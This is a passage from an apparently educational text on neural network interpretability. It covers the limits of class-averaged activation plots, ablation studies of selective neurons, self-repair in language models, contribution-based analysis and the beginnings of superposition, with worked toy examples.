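Neuron fc6.1199 shows how far these measures can diverge:

| Measure | Score of fc6.1199 for Monarch butterflies |
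|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest images that are Monarchs (precision) | 0.98 |
| Index based on class means (CCMAS) | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarchs that are among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |

This neuron's activations for Monarch images range from 0 to 95, but a class-average plot would show only their mean, 39.2. The CCMAS score implies a mean of about 1.6 for all other images, so the plot would support calling the neuron a butterfly detector. The neuron also qualifies as one by the standard of an earlier study, which required a precision above 0.75. Yet 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images don't activate it at all, and AlexNet classified all 72 correctly, so the network can recognise a Monarch when this neuron outputs zero.

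Gale and colleagues also stress that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the highest informedness show something other than a Monarch. This is mostly because Monarchs are rare, appearing in only about one image in 580. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold for 94% of Monarchs and 12% of other images, which gives an informedness of 0.82. Some 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other images would then pass, so about 99% of the passing images would show something else. The wide range of activations among the Monarchs is better evidence against the label, because it doesn't depend on how many other images there are.

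The class a neuron appears to prefer can change with the measure. For conv5.183, a neuron in an earlier layer, the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor", but the single most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever. When volunteers looked at images that a program had generated to activate the neuron strongly, they named dogs, which a plot of class averages would not have suggested.

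Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They think unit fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. That is a reasonable claim, but it differs from saying that the unit detects butterflies.

### Distributions and normalised averages

Smaller networks show similarly uneven responses. In *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)*, Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on MNIST digits and drew boxplots of single neurons' activations for each class. One neuron in a layer of 128 had a wide range of activations for one class and stayed near zero for four others. They concluded that the activations often didn't follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that a mean and standard deviation describe well. They judged this by eye, and their figure shows only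 three neurons.

One of their methods for classifying a new input nevertheless uses only each neuron's class mean and standard deviation. It measures how many standard deviations each activation lies from the class mean, and averages the results over the layer. In the sum network, the class 0 activations of *h*₁ are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 1 therefore counts as perfectly typical of class 0, although it occurs only in class 1. The summary of *h*₁ is wrong, although other neurons in the layer may correct the error.

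Many people who plot class averages also normalise them. In the doctoral dissertation *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Krug (2024) computes each neuron's mean activation for every group of inputs, then subtracts the neuron's average over all groups. Without this step, neurons that are strongly active for every group can hide smaller differences. To demonstrate this, Krug altered an MNIST network's activations so that 20 neurons were highly active for all ten digits. After the subtraction, the plot showed that these neurons were less active for 4 and 9 than for 3 and 5.

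In the sum network, the same subtraction turns the row of *h*₁ from 1, 1 into 0, 0, so the neuron that identifies the class disappears from the plot. The row of *h*₂ becomes 0.25, −0.25. A reader who doesn't know about the subtraction might mistake −0.25 for an activation, although a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number.

Normalisation can also change how similar the classes appear. Krug gives an example with two neurons and three groups, whose averages are (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0). One common measure, the cosine distance, is 0 for patterns that point the same way, 1 for patterns at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Before normalisation, the three distances lie between 0.004 and 0.121; afterwards, they lie between 1.29 and 1.69. Krug counts this as an advantage because the groups become easier to tell apart. It is one if the aim is to find differences, but a reader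 who sees only the normalised version can't tell whether the original patterns were nearly the same. (The ordinary straight-line distance between the groups doesn't change.)

Krug also warns that averaging works badly for varied groups. Images of musical instruments, for example, may have no visual feature in common, so the average removes the features of violins and drums along with the differences between individual photographs. Averaging can also fail for a uniform group if its members are not aligned. When Krug placed MNIST digits at random positions in a larger blank image, the average image of each class no longer showed a recognisable digit. After she centred each picture on the point that most affected the network's prediction, many of the shapes reappeared. Layers that preserve position have the same problem, because a neuron may respond strongly to every image of a class but at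 a different place each time.

### When averaging hides almost nothing

If all members of a class produced the same activations, the class average would lose nothing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers approach this condition in their last hidden layer. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven standard image collections, continuing long after the networks could label nearly every training image correctly, and named the resulting pattern **neural collapse**.

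In neural collapse, the activations for images of the same class gather around their class mean. The class means also spread out evenly, becoming equally far from the average of all classes. The cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from that average, approaches −1/(*C* − 1), where *C* is the number of classes. The angle approaches 120 degrees for three classes, like the angle between two corners of an equilateral triangle measured from its center, and about 96 degrees for ten. The weights into each output line up with the mean of the corresponding class, and the network ends up assigning each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

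A per-input plot of such a layer, with the columns grouped by class, consists of clean blocks because each neuron's activation hardly varies within a class. These blocks show little about what the network has learned about the classes, since the labels determine which images belong together and the angles between the class means depend only on the number of classes. The mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks. A network that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their fur could both end up with this arrangement. The definition also allows the whole arrangement to be rotated, so it doesn't determine which neurons are active for which class.

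Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of neural collapse. That is fair for the network's last step, which becomes a simple comparison with class means. However, neural collapse does not explain most of the mechanism, which is how the earlier layers turn a photograph of a cat into activations close to the cat mean.

The choice of images in the plot also matters. Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it failed on test images for ResNet-18, an image network, when trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The paper also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training images went with worse test performance, whereas Papyan and colleagues had seen test performance improve as the collapse progressed. Tidy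 blocks are therefore not a dependable sign that a network will do well on new images.

According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the blocks emerge gradually during training, starting before the network has fitted all of its training images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the collapse depends partly on the number of parameters, the quantity that training minimises and the method used to minimise it. Averaging loses the least information in a fully collapsed layer, but the averages there mostly reproduce the labels.

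### Ramps or steps in the brain

Neuroscientists have long argued about a similar loss, caused by averaging over repeated trials instead of over the members of a class. The dispute concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain where neurons respond as the animal decides where to look. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement. When averaged over many trials, the firing rates of many LIP neurons ramp gradually up or down before the decision. Researchers commonly interpret this ramp as evidence accumulating in the neuron.

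Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that sudden jumps at different times could produce a gradual ramp when averaged. Suppose a neuron jumps from 0 to 10 spikes per second in each of five trials, after 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. The average then climbs through 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, although the rate doesn't rise gradually in any single trial. Latimer and colleagues fitted a stepping model and a ramping model to the single-trial activity of 40 neurons, and the stepping model fitted 31 of them better.

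In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the comparison was unfair. The jump in the stepping model could occur at any time, but the ramp in the ramping model had to start at a fixed moment, even though the monkeys probably used only a short part of each trial to decide. They also cited experiments that presented the evidence as a sequence of shapes, in which LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts with each shape. In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied that these points did not affect their finding that stepping was a better statistical description of most of the neurons.

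The result depended on the details of the ramping model. When Zoltowski and colleagues made that model more flexible in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), it accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. For many neurons, the inferred ramps were also so noisy that the two models were hard to tell apart.

In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal for each trial. Unlike the smooth averages, these signals meandered and spread apart over time, as they would if the brain were adding up noisy evidence. This is strong support for gradual accumulation in the population, though three of the scientists, including Shadlen, had also signed the 2016 comment. It is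 weaker evidence about single neurons, because combining neurons is another kind of averaging. Latimer and colleagues noted in 2015 that a population could ramp on a single trial if its neurons stepped at different times.

### What per-input plots recover

Neuroscientists average partly because single recordings are noisy. In artificial networks, as Krug notes, one can read the activations directly, so there is no measurement noise to remove. Anyone with access to the network can plot each input separately instead of averaging over the class. For the sum network, this shows that the class 0 mean of *h*₁ is an average of 0s and 2s. For the difference network, it shows that *g*₁ and *g*₂ are active for different inputs. For AlexNet, it would show that fc6.1199 is zero for some Monarch images.

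That last result depends on which Monarch images are in the plot. A random selection of 20 has about a 30% chance of including none of the 72 silent cases, and a selection of the most activating images will never include one. Gale and colleagues avoided this problem with jitterplots, which show every image as a dot positioned by the activation of a single neuron. A jitterplot can hold many more images than a readable heatmap, but it shows only one neuron at a time, so it again loses the combinations of activations.

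Even a plot of every available input leaves out the inputs that nobody collected. In the sum network, *h*₂ computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), so it is active whenever the inputs sum to more than 1. Among the four plotted inputs, only (1, 1) does, so the per-input plot seems to justify labeling *h*₂ "both inputs on". But the input (2, 0) also gives an activation of 1, with the second input off. More data made of zeros and ones would not show which description is right, because both fit every such input.

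For larger inputs, the plots cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Beyenne's nine-by-nine grid allows 2⁸¹ different drawings, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and the plots cover 26 of them, one for each letter of the alphabet. The recordings from AlexNet cover hundreds of thousands of photographs, but only ones it classified correctly. They can't show how fc6.1199 responds to a misclassified photograph of a Monarch or to a pencil drawing of one.

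## Does a neuron that responds to one class matter for recognising it?

AlexNet recognised 72 photographs of Monarch butterflies while its "butterfly" neuron, fc6.1199, output zero, so recognising those didn't depend on the neuron. An activation plot can't show whether the neuron was necessary for the other 1,169 Monarch photographs, because it records the neuron's output, not how later layers use it. Setting the neuron's output to zero and counting the network's mistakes tests this directly. From 2018 on, several groups ran such tests on neurons that respond mainly to one class, and they disagreed about how much these neurons matter.

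### Selectivity and ablation in two small networks

The **class selectivity index** is the same measure as the CCMAS that Gale and colleagues calculated for the butterfly neuron. Let *μ*ₘₐₓ be the neuron's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ its mean activation over all the other classes. Then

selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)

The index is 0 for a ReLU neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that is active for only one class. A neuron with a mean activation of 3 for its strongest class and 1 across the others has an index of 0.5. A reader can calculate the index for each row of a class-average plot. Rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change its index, because the scaling factor multiplies both means and cancels.

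**Ablation** measures how much the network depends on the neuron. The experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at one value for every input, usually zero, leaves all the weights as they are, and tests how much worse the network does. (A related technique, activation patching, replaces the activation with one recorded on a different input.)

Both measures are easy to work out for the sum network and the difference network. Let an output of 0.5 or more count as class 1, and anything lower as class 0. Both networks then classify all four inputs correctly until someone silences a neuron:

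| Silenced neuron | Its selectivity | Outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Accuracy | On class 0 | On class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ (sum network) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| *h*₂ (sum network) | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| *g*₁ (difference network) | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| *g*₂ (difference network) | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 75% | 100% | 50% |

In the sum network, *h*₁ has no selectivity but matters more than *h*₂. Without *h*₁ the network does no better than chance, while without *h*₂ it still classifies three out of four inputs correctly. The index does not reflect *h*₁'s importance because it compares class means, which are equal for this neuron.

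A different measure, mutual information, would rank the two neurons correctly here. It measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. It is 1 bit for *h*₁, whose activation determines the class, and about 0.31 bits for *h*₂.

The result also depends on the value at which we fix the neuron. If we hold *h*₁ at its mean of 1 instead of 0, the outputs become 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the accuracy is 75%, the same as for silencing *h*₂. In larger networks, neither value consistently does more damage. Fixing neurons at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero in one set of image networks, and slightly less in a few cases in another, so the studies below used zero.

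### Little relation to overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) began the dispute with *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They studied three networks: one with two hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They silenced single neurons in the MNIST network and whole channels in the other two, and compared the selectivity index of each neuron or channel with the resulting rise in the network's test error.

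They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same order). For the digit network the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance, and silencing many of the highly selective neurons had very little effect. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. On ImageNet, too, silencing selective channels did no more harm than silencing unselective ones. Mutual information predicted importance no better than selectivity did, even though it picks out neurons like *h*₁.

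Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation lowered the selectivity of a network's channels. This common training step brings each channel's activations to a standard mean and spread, and usually improves performance. They suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and warned that methods that study networks through such neurons may mislead. The warning applies to anyone who scans a class-average plot for rows with one dark cell.

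They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or textures. The distinction mattered in work by Ukita, which later papers in the dispute cite. There, silencing neurons selective for the orientation of edges did more harm than silencing unselective ones, at least in early layers. A neuron that responds to vertical edges will have low class selectivity if vertical edges occur in every class, and the network may depend on it for that reason.

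### Large damage to a few classes

When there are many classes, overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one of them. Suppose a network has 365 equally large classes, and silencing a neuron lowers accuracy on one class by 23 percentage points. If accuracy on the other classes doesn't change, overall accuracy falls by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore looked at each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Silencing a channel that responded to waterfalls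 lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the channels in that layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when silenced.

Some class will always lose the most accuracy, even by chance, so the largest drop needs a baseline. Places has 200 test images per class, so a 10-point drop means 20 more mistakes, which is unlikely to be noise. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's activations at random, silenced one of the new directions, and rotated back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they silenced a real channel. This supports the idea that single neurons in a ReLU layer have a special role, which the privileged-basis argument had only made plausible.

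They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a channel's selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell when it was removed. But they found that removing more selective channels did more damage to the worst-hit class, and they called this relation particularly strong. In the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom had worked on the original study, put the correlation at about 0.22 and called it relatively weak. They wrote that some highly selective neurons were critical for a class but many were unimportant. "Relatively weak" seems the fairer description, since a rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks.

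Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from removing a channel, based on the channel's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On channels from networks it had not been trained on, its predictions were correct 38% of the time, against about 0.3% for random guessing. So selectivity carries a lot of information about a neuron's role, but the prediction was still wrong for most channels.

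In a further experiment, they silenced channels one after another, each time choosing the one that would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Silencing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40. Silencing ten random channels had almost no effect. Recognition of a class evidently depends on a small part of the layer. But they chose the channels for their effect on accuracy, not for their selectivity, so the result doesn't show that someone could have found them by looking at a plot.

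### Comparing neurons within one layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suspected that the negative results came from analysing neurons from different layers together. Neurons in later layers tend to be more selective than those in early ones, as Morcos and colleagues had also observed, but silencing early neurons tends to do more harm because the later layers depend on their output.

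In an invented example, two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and silencing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points, respectively. Two neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and silencing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, silencing the more selective neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons the rank correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy is −0.6. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

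To test the idea, Amjad and colleagues trained ordinary networks without convolutions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each setting, they averaged results over 50 networks with different random starts, or 35 for CIFAR-10. They ranked the neurons and silenced a growing number of them from the top or bottom of the ranking, rather than silencing each one on its own. They ranked by mutual information and by their own selectivity measure, which is high if a neuron's activations for some class are distributed very differently from its activations in general.

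When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, silencing those with the least information about the class did more harm than silencing neurons at random. Most of these neurons were in the first layer. When they ranked each layer separately, in most ReLU networks silencing the most informative or selective neurons did the most harm, and silencing the least informative ones did little. One exception was the second layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, where silencing the least selective neurons did more harm than silencing neurons at random. The relation between a neuron's informativeness or selectivity and the harm from silencing it was weak in networks with sigmoid neurons and in networks with batch normalisation.

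Amjad and colleagues concluded that Simpson's paradox reconciles their results with the earlier ones. Mixing layers probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because when Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, it was still negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, though absent in the later ones. Batch normalisation may also contribute, because Morcos and colleagues used it in their image networks, and it weakened the relation in the tests by Amjad and colleagues as well.

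### What marks out an important neuron

If selectivity is an unreliable sign of a neuron's importance, something else might be a better one. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used a digit-recognition network small enough to examine neuron by neuron, with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The network's accuracy was 94.6%.

| Silenced neuron in the first layer | Loss of overall accuracy (points) | Effect on single digits |
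|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 *gains* 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | mostly affects 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect on any digit |

Neuron 19 is the easiest to describe, because removing it affects mainly one digit. Neuron 12 has no such simple description, yet removing it has almost four times as much effect overall. This fits the first finding by Morcos and colleagues, but the comparison uses only a few neurons from one network.

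The larger test in the same study covered 400 neurons from 20 newly trained networks. Meyes and colleagues measured how far each neuron's incoming weights had moved from their random starting distribution during training, and did not consider class selectivity. Neurons whose weights had changed more were generally more important. An activation plot doesn't show these weight changes. Barrett and colleagues likewise name the total size of a channel's weights as one of the best known signs of its importance.

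*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study of three small image networks, compared several ways of colouring the same map of neurons. The neurons most selective for a class were often not the ones most active for an example of it, and neither group matched the neurons whose removal most affected recognition of that class. The comparison is largely visual, but it suggests that picking the brightest cells in a column, picking the most selective rows and running ablations may each give a different list of important neurons.

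### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a finished network whose other neurons learned to work with the silenced one. So even large damage, however it is measured, doesn't show that the network had to become selective to learn the task.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the networks were trained to do. To the usual training error they added a term for the mean selectivity of the network's channels:

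quantity to minimise = training error − *α* × mean selectivity

Training lowers selectivity when *α* is negative and raises it when *α* is positive. They trained 20 networks for each setting. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an *α* of −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before this advantage disappeared. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive *α* they tried, and at *α* = 5 the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

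A network could cheat in this experiment by moving its selectivity out of single neurons and into mixtures of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the mixture with the highest selectivity, and found that its selectivity also fell as they increased the pressure. (In the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed, which makes sense so close to an output that has to separate the classes.)

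The index can also fall because a neuron's activation rises by the same amount for every input. A neuron with class means of 0.5 and 0 has a selectivity of 1. If its activation rises by 10 for every input, the means become 10.5 and 10 and the selectivity falls to 0.02, yet the neuron separates the classes as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos compared their networks with a method that ignores such shifts, and still found that the hidden layers of the less selective networks differed from those of the ordinary ones. So shifts may account for some of the reduction in selectivity, but they can't be the only change.

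The result is good evidence that image networks do not need much of the class selectivity they normally learn. It does not show that an ordinary network does not use its selective neurons. The sum network solves XOR with a mean selectivity of 0.5 and the difference network with a mean of 1, so the task does not require a selectivity of 1. However, silencing either neuron in the difference network still makes it fail on an input.

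### Where the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the fact that the studies changed different things and measured different effects:

| Study | Change to the network | Effect measured | Relation to class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | silencing one neuron or channel | test error over all classes | none or negative |
| Zhou and colleagues | silencing one channel | accuracy on the worst-hit class | positive but fairly weak |
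| Amjad and colleagues | silencing many neurons of one layer | accuracy over all classes | positive in most ReLU networks |
| Leavitt and Morcos | training for lower or higher selectivity | accuracy over all classes | lower is mostly harmless, higher is harmful |

The results of Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. are compatible, because a channel that detects beds can be vital for recognising bedrooms but irrelevant to average accuracy over 365 classes. Leavitt and Morcos's results from retrained networks are also compatible with the bedroom result, because a network that never developed a bed channel must have learned to recognise bedrooms in some other way.

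The results for single layers are harder to reconcile. Morcos and colleagues found no positive relation in any part of their CIFAR-10 network, whereas Amjad and colleagues found one in most of their ReLU networks. The two groups used different types of network, measures of selectivity and ways of silencing neurons, and neither study varied these one at a time. Until someone does, a selective row in a class-average plot is a reasonable hint about which class a neuron affects, but a poor guide to how much the whole network depends on it.

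### Copies that hide each other's importance

Amjad and colleagues silenced neurons in groups because several neurons can carry the same signal. This redundancy can mislead someone reading a plot in one direction and someone running ablations in the other.

Suppose the sum network has three copies of *h*₁, each with an outgoing weight of ⅓, so it computes the same function as before. Three of the four rows in the plot now match, so the feature may look especially important. Silencing any one copy changes the outputs to 0, 0.67, 0.67 and −0.67. These are all still on the correct side of 0.5, so accuracy stays at 100%, and an experimenter who tests the copies one by one would conclude that none of them matters. Silencing two together lowers the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to 0.33, and accuracy falls to 50%. The signal is as necessary as it was in the original network, although the plot exaggerates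 its importance and single ablations hide it.

Trained networks show the same signs. In a 500-neuron layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network could no longer classify. If they left about 100 of those 250 active, any damage was negligible. In the small digit network, Meyes and colleagues found pairs of neurons that did more harm when silenced together than the sum of the harm from silencing each alone. For one pair, the network classified more than half of all the 6s correctly when either neuron was silenced alone, but wrongly when both were.

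They interpret such pairs as redundant, which is plausible, but neurons that respond to different things can produce the same result. Suppose the score for "6" leads the next-best score by 1.0, and two neurons each add 0.6 to this lead, one by responding to a loop and the other by responding to a curved stroke. The network can lose either neuron and still answer "6", but not both. To establish redundancy, one must also show that the two neurons carry the same signal. A per-input plot is useful for this because copies have matching rows.

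The same doubt applies to ablation results for whole classes. In the 2020 study, silencing a random half of each layer in a digit network impaired recognition of 7 the most and 3 the least, although the images of both were equally easy to separate from the rest. The network may have used more of its neurons for 7, or it may have stored 3 more redundantly. The ablations alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

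### Neurons that take over

A copy is at least visible in the plot. A backup may not be. Let us add a neuron *b* in a later layer of the sum network, which reads the two inputs as well as *h*₁:

- *b* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *h*₁)
- output = *h*₁ + *b* − 2*h*₂

While *h*₁ is working, *b* is 0 for every input, because *h*₁ is never smaller than *x*₁ + *x*₂. Its row in the plot is blank and silencing it changes nothing, so *b* looks like a dead neuron. But if *h*₁ is silenced, *b* becomes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and gives 0, 1, 1 and 2, the same activations *h*₁ would have had, so the output doesn't change for any input. Ablating either neuron alone would suggest that it has no role, and only ablating both lowers the accuracy to 50%.

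Language models contain something similar. Each layer receives the running total of the earlier layers' results and adds its own, so a later layer can respond to what an earlier one failed to add. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using questions of factual recall. When they silenced an attention layer (a layer that moves information between the words of a text), another attention layer compensated by contributing more to the model's preferred next word.

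McGrath and colleagues found the effect even in models trained without dropout, a technique that silences random neurons during training and so favours networks that have backups. The effect was also fairly local, since silencing one layer affected only a small number of later ones.

Their second finding shows another way the same result can arise. Some late layers made up of ordinary hidden neurons lower the score of the most likely next word. If such a layer lowers the score by less when an earlier layer has not raised it, silencing the earlier layer will reduce the final score by less than that layer contributed. Suppose an earlier layer adds 3 to the score and a later one subtracts 1 in response. Silencing the earlier layer then lowers the final score by 2 instead of 3, although no other part of the model has learned to do what that layer does.

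Part of the compensation can come from rescaling. Language models usually rescale the running total of their components' outputs to a standard size before they calculate the final output. Suppose one component adds a vector of length 3 and the rest of the model adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total has a length of 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the rest of the model contributes 0.8. If the first component is silenced, the total has a length of 4 and the rest contributes 1, which is a quarter more, although its own output is the same.

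Researchers now call such compensation self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) both examine it. It differs from the recovery that Meyes and colleagues observed in VGG19, an image network. They removed about 80% of the channels in one of its two most important layers, retraining the network after each of several steps, and it recovered to within 4 points of its original accuracy. The remaining channels learned to compensate through that retraining. In self-repair, the weights stay fixed, and the network compensates as soon as a layer is silenced, on the same input. A small effect from an ablation therefore can't show that the silenced part was idle in the intact model.

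### Contributions instead of activations

Another approach is to calculate how much each neuron adds to the output while the network runs normally. In the sum network, the output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, so for the input (1, 1) the activations are 2 and 1, while the contributions are 2 and −2. A plot of activations shows that both neurons are active, but a plot of contributions also shows that *h*₂ matters because it cancels *h*₁.

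Contributions also stay the same under some changes that alter an activation plot. If *h*₁ is ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, its contribution for (1, 1) is 20 × 0.1, still 2. An idle neuron with an outgoing weight of zero contributes nothing, however neat its row looks. Three copies of *h*₁ contribute ⅔ each, which still sum to 2.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method for large networks, called CODEC. In a deep network, a neuron's effect passes through many later layers, so there is no single outgoing weight to multiply by. A simple estimate of its contribution is its activation times the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. This estimate can be noisy because the gradient is accurate only for very small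 changes. CODEC's standard version instead averages the gradient over ten steps from a baseline to the actual activations. The contributions then add up to the output being explained, which in the image networks was the score of the class the network ranked highest.

Melander and colleagues calculated activations and contributions for 50,000 ImageNet photographs in ResNet-50, and found several differences between them:

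- In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many channels that are active for a picture have little to do with the answer.
- Unlike ReLU activations, contributions can be negative. A channel that is bright in an activation plot may be lowering the score of the class.
- In early layers, channels that raised the score strongly at some positions in the picture tended to lower it strongly at others. In later layers these two effects became less and less connected, a change that the activations don't reveal.

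In the second part of the method, Melander and colleagues looked for groups of channels that act together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, to rebuild each photograph's contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. For comparison, they did the same with activations. Both versions rebuilt their data about equally well, but the modes from contributions matched ImageNet classes more closely, especially in the middle layers.

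That comparison slightly favours contributions, because each one is calculated for the score of a particular class and so already reflects the choice of class. The ablation tests are better evidence. Silencing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the selected channels were kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across all thousand classes, both kinds of ablation worked better with channels chosen by contribution than with channels chosen by activation. The same advantage appeared in a vision transformer, an image network with a different design, although ablations worked less well there overall.

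These tests confirm that small groups of channels can be necessary for a class, as Zhou and colleagues had found by trying out ablations. They also show that one can find such groups more reliably from how the channels affect the output than from when they are active. The published analysis covers only selected blocks of ResNet-50, builds its modes from positive contributions only, and has not yet been used to interpret a language model. Contributions also describe only the network as it normally runs, when the backup neuron *b* outputs zero for every input. Its contribution is therefore zero, even though it keeps the network working when *h*₁ is silenced.

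## What if one neuron responds to several unrelated things?

Silencing the "bed" channel that Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet most hurt recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms, which both contain beds. Other neurons respond to things with no such obvious connection. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Nguyen and colleagues published an early example in 2016, and Olah and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2017 with a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces as well as car bodies. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is **polysemantic**, and one that responds to only one is monosemantic.

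Whether two things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron in a language model that is active for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than to two separate meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such shared word forms distort the usual measures of polysemanticity. Shared word forms can't explain why a neuron would respond to both animal faces and car bodies, though.

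### Three features on two neurons

A network may have polysemantic neurons because it stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping patterns of activation. This is **superposition**. The following example uses the design studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with three features (A, B and C) and two hidden neurons that have no activation function. Each feature has its own pattern across the two neurons:

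- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, the patterns have the same length and lie 120 degrees apart. (The number 0.87 is short for √3/2.) If several features are on, their patterns add up. The network then reads the features back out with the same weights, transposed, and a ReLU:

*s* = *Wx*, output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*s*)

Here *x* lists which features are on, *s* holds the two hidden activations, and the columns of *W* are the three patterns. Each output is the ReLU of the inner product of *s* with one feature's pattern. When only A is on, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0.

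| | A | B | C | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *s*₂ | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| output for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| output for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| output for C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

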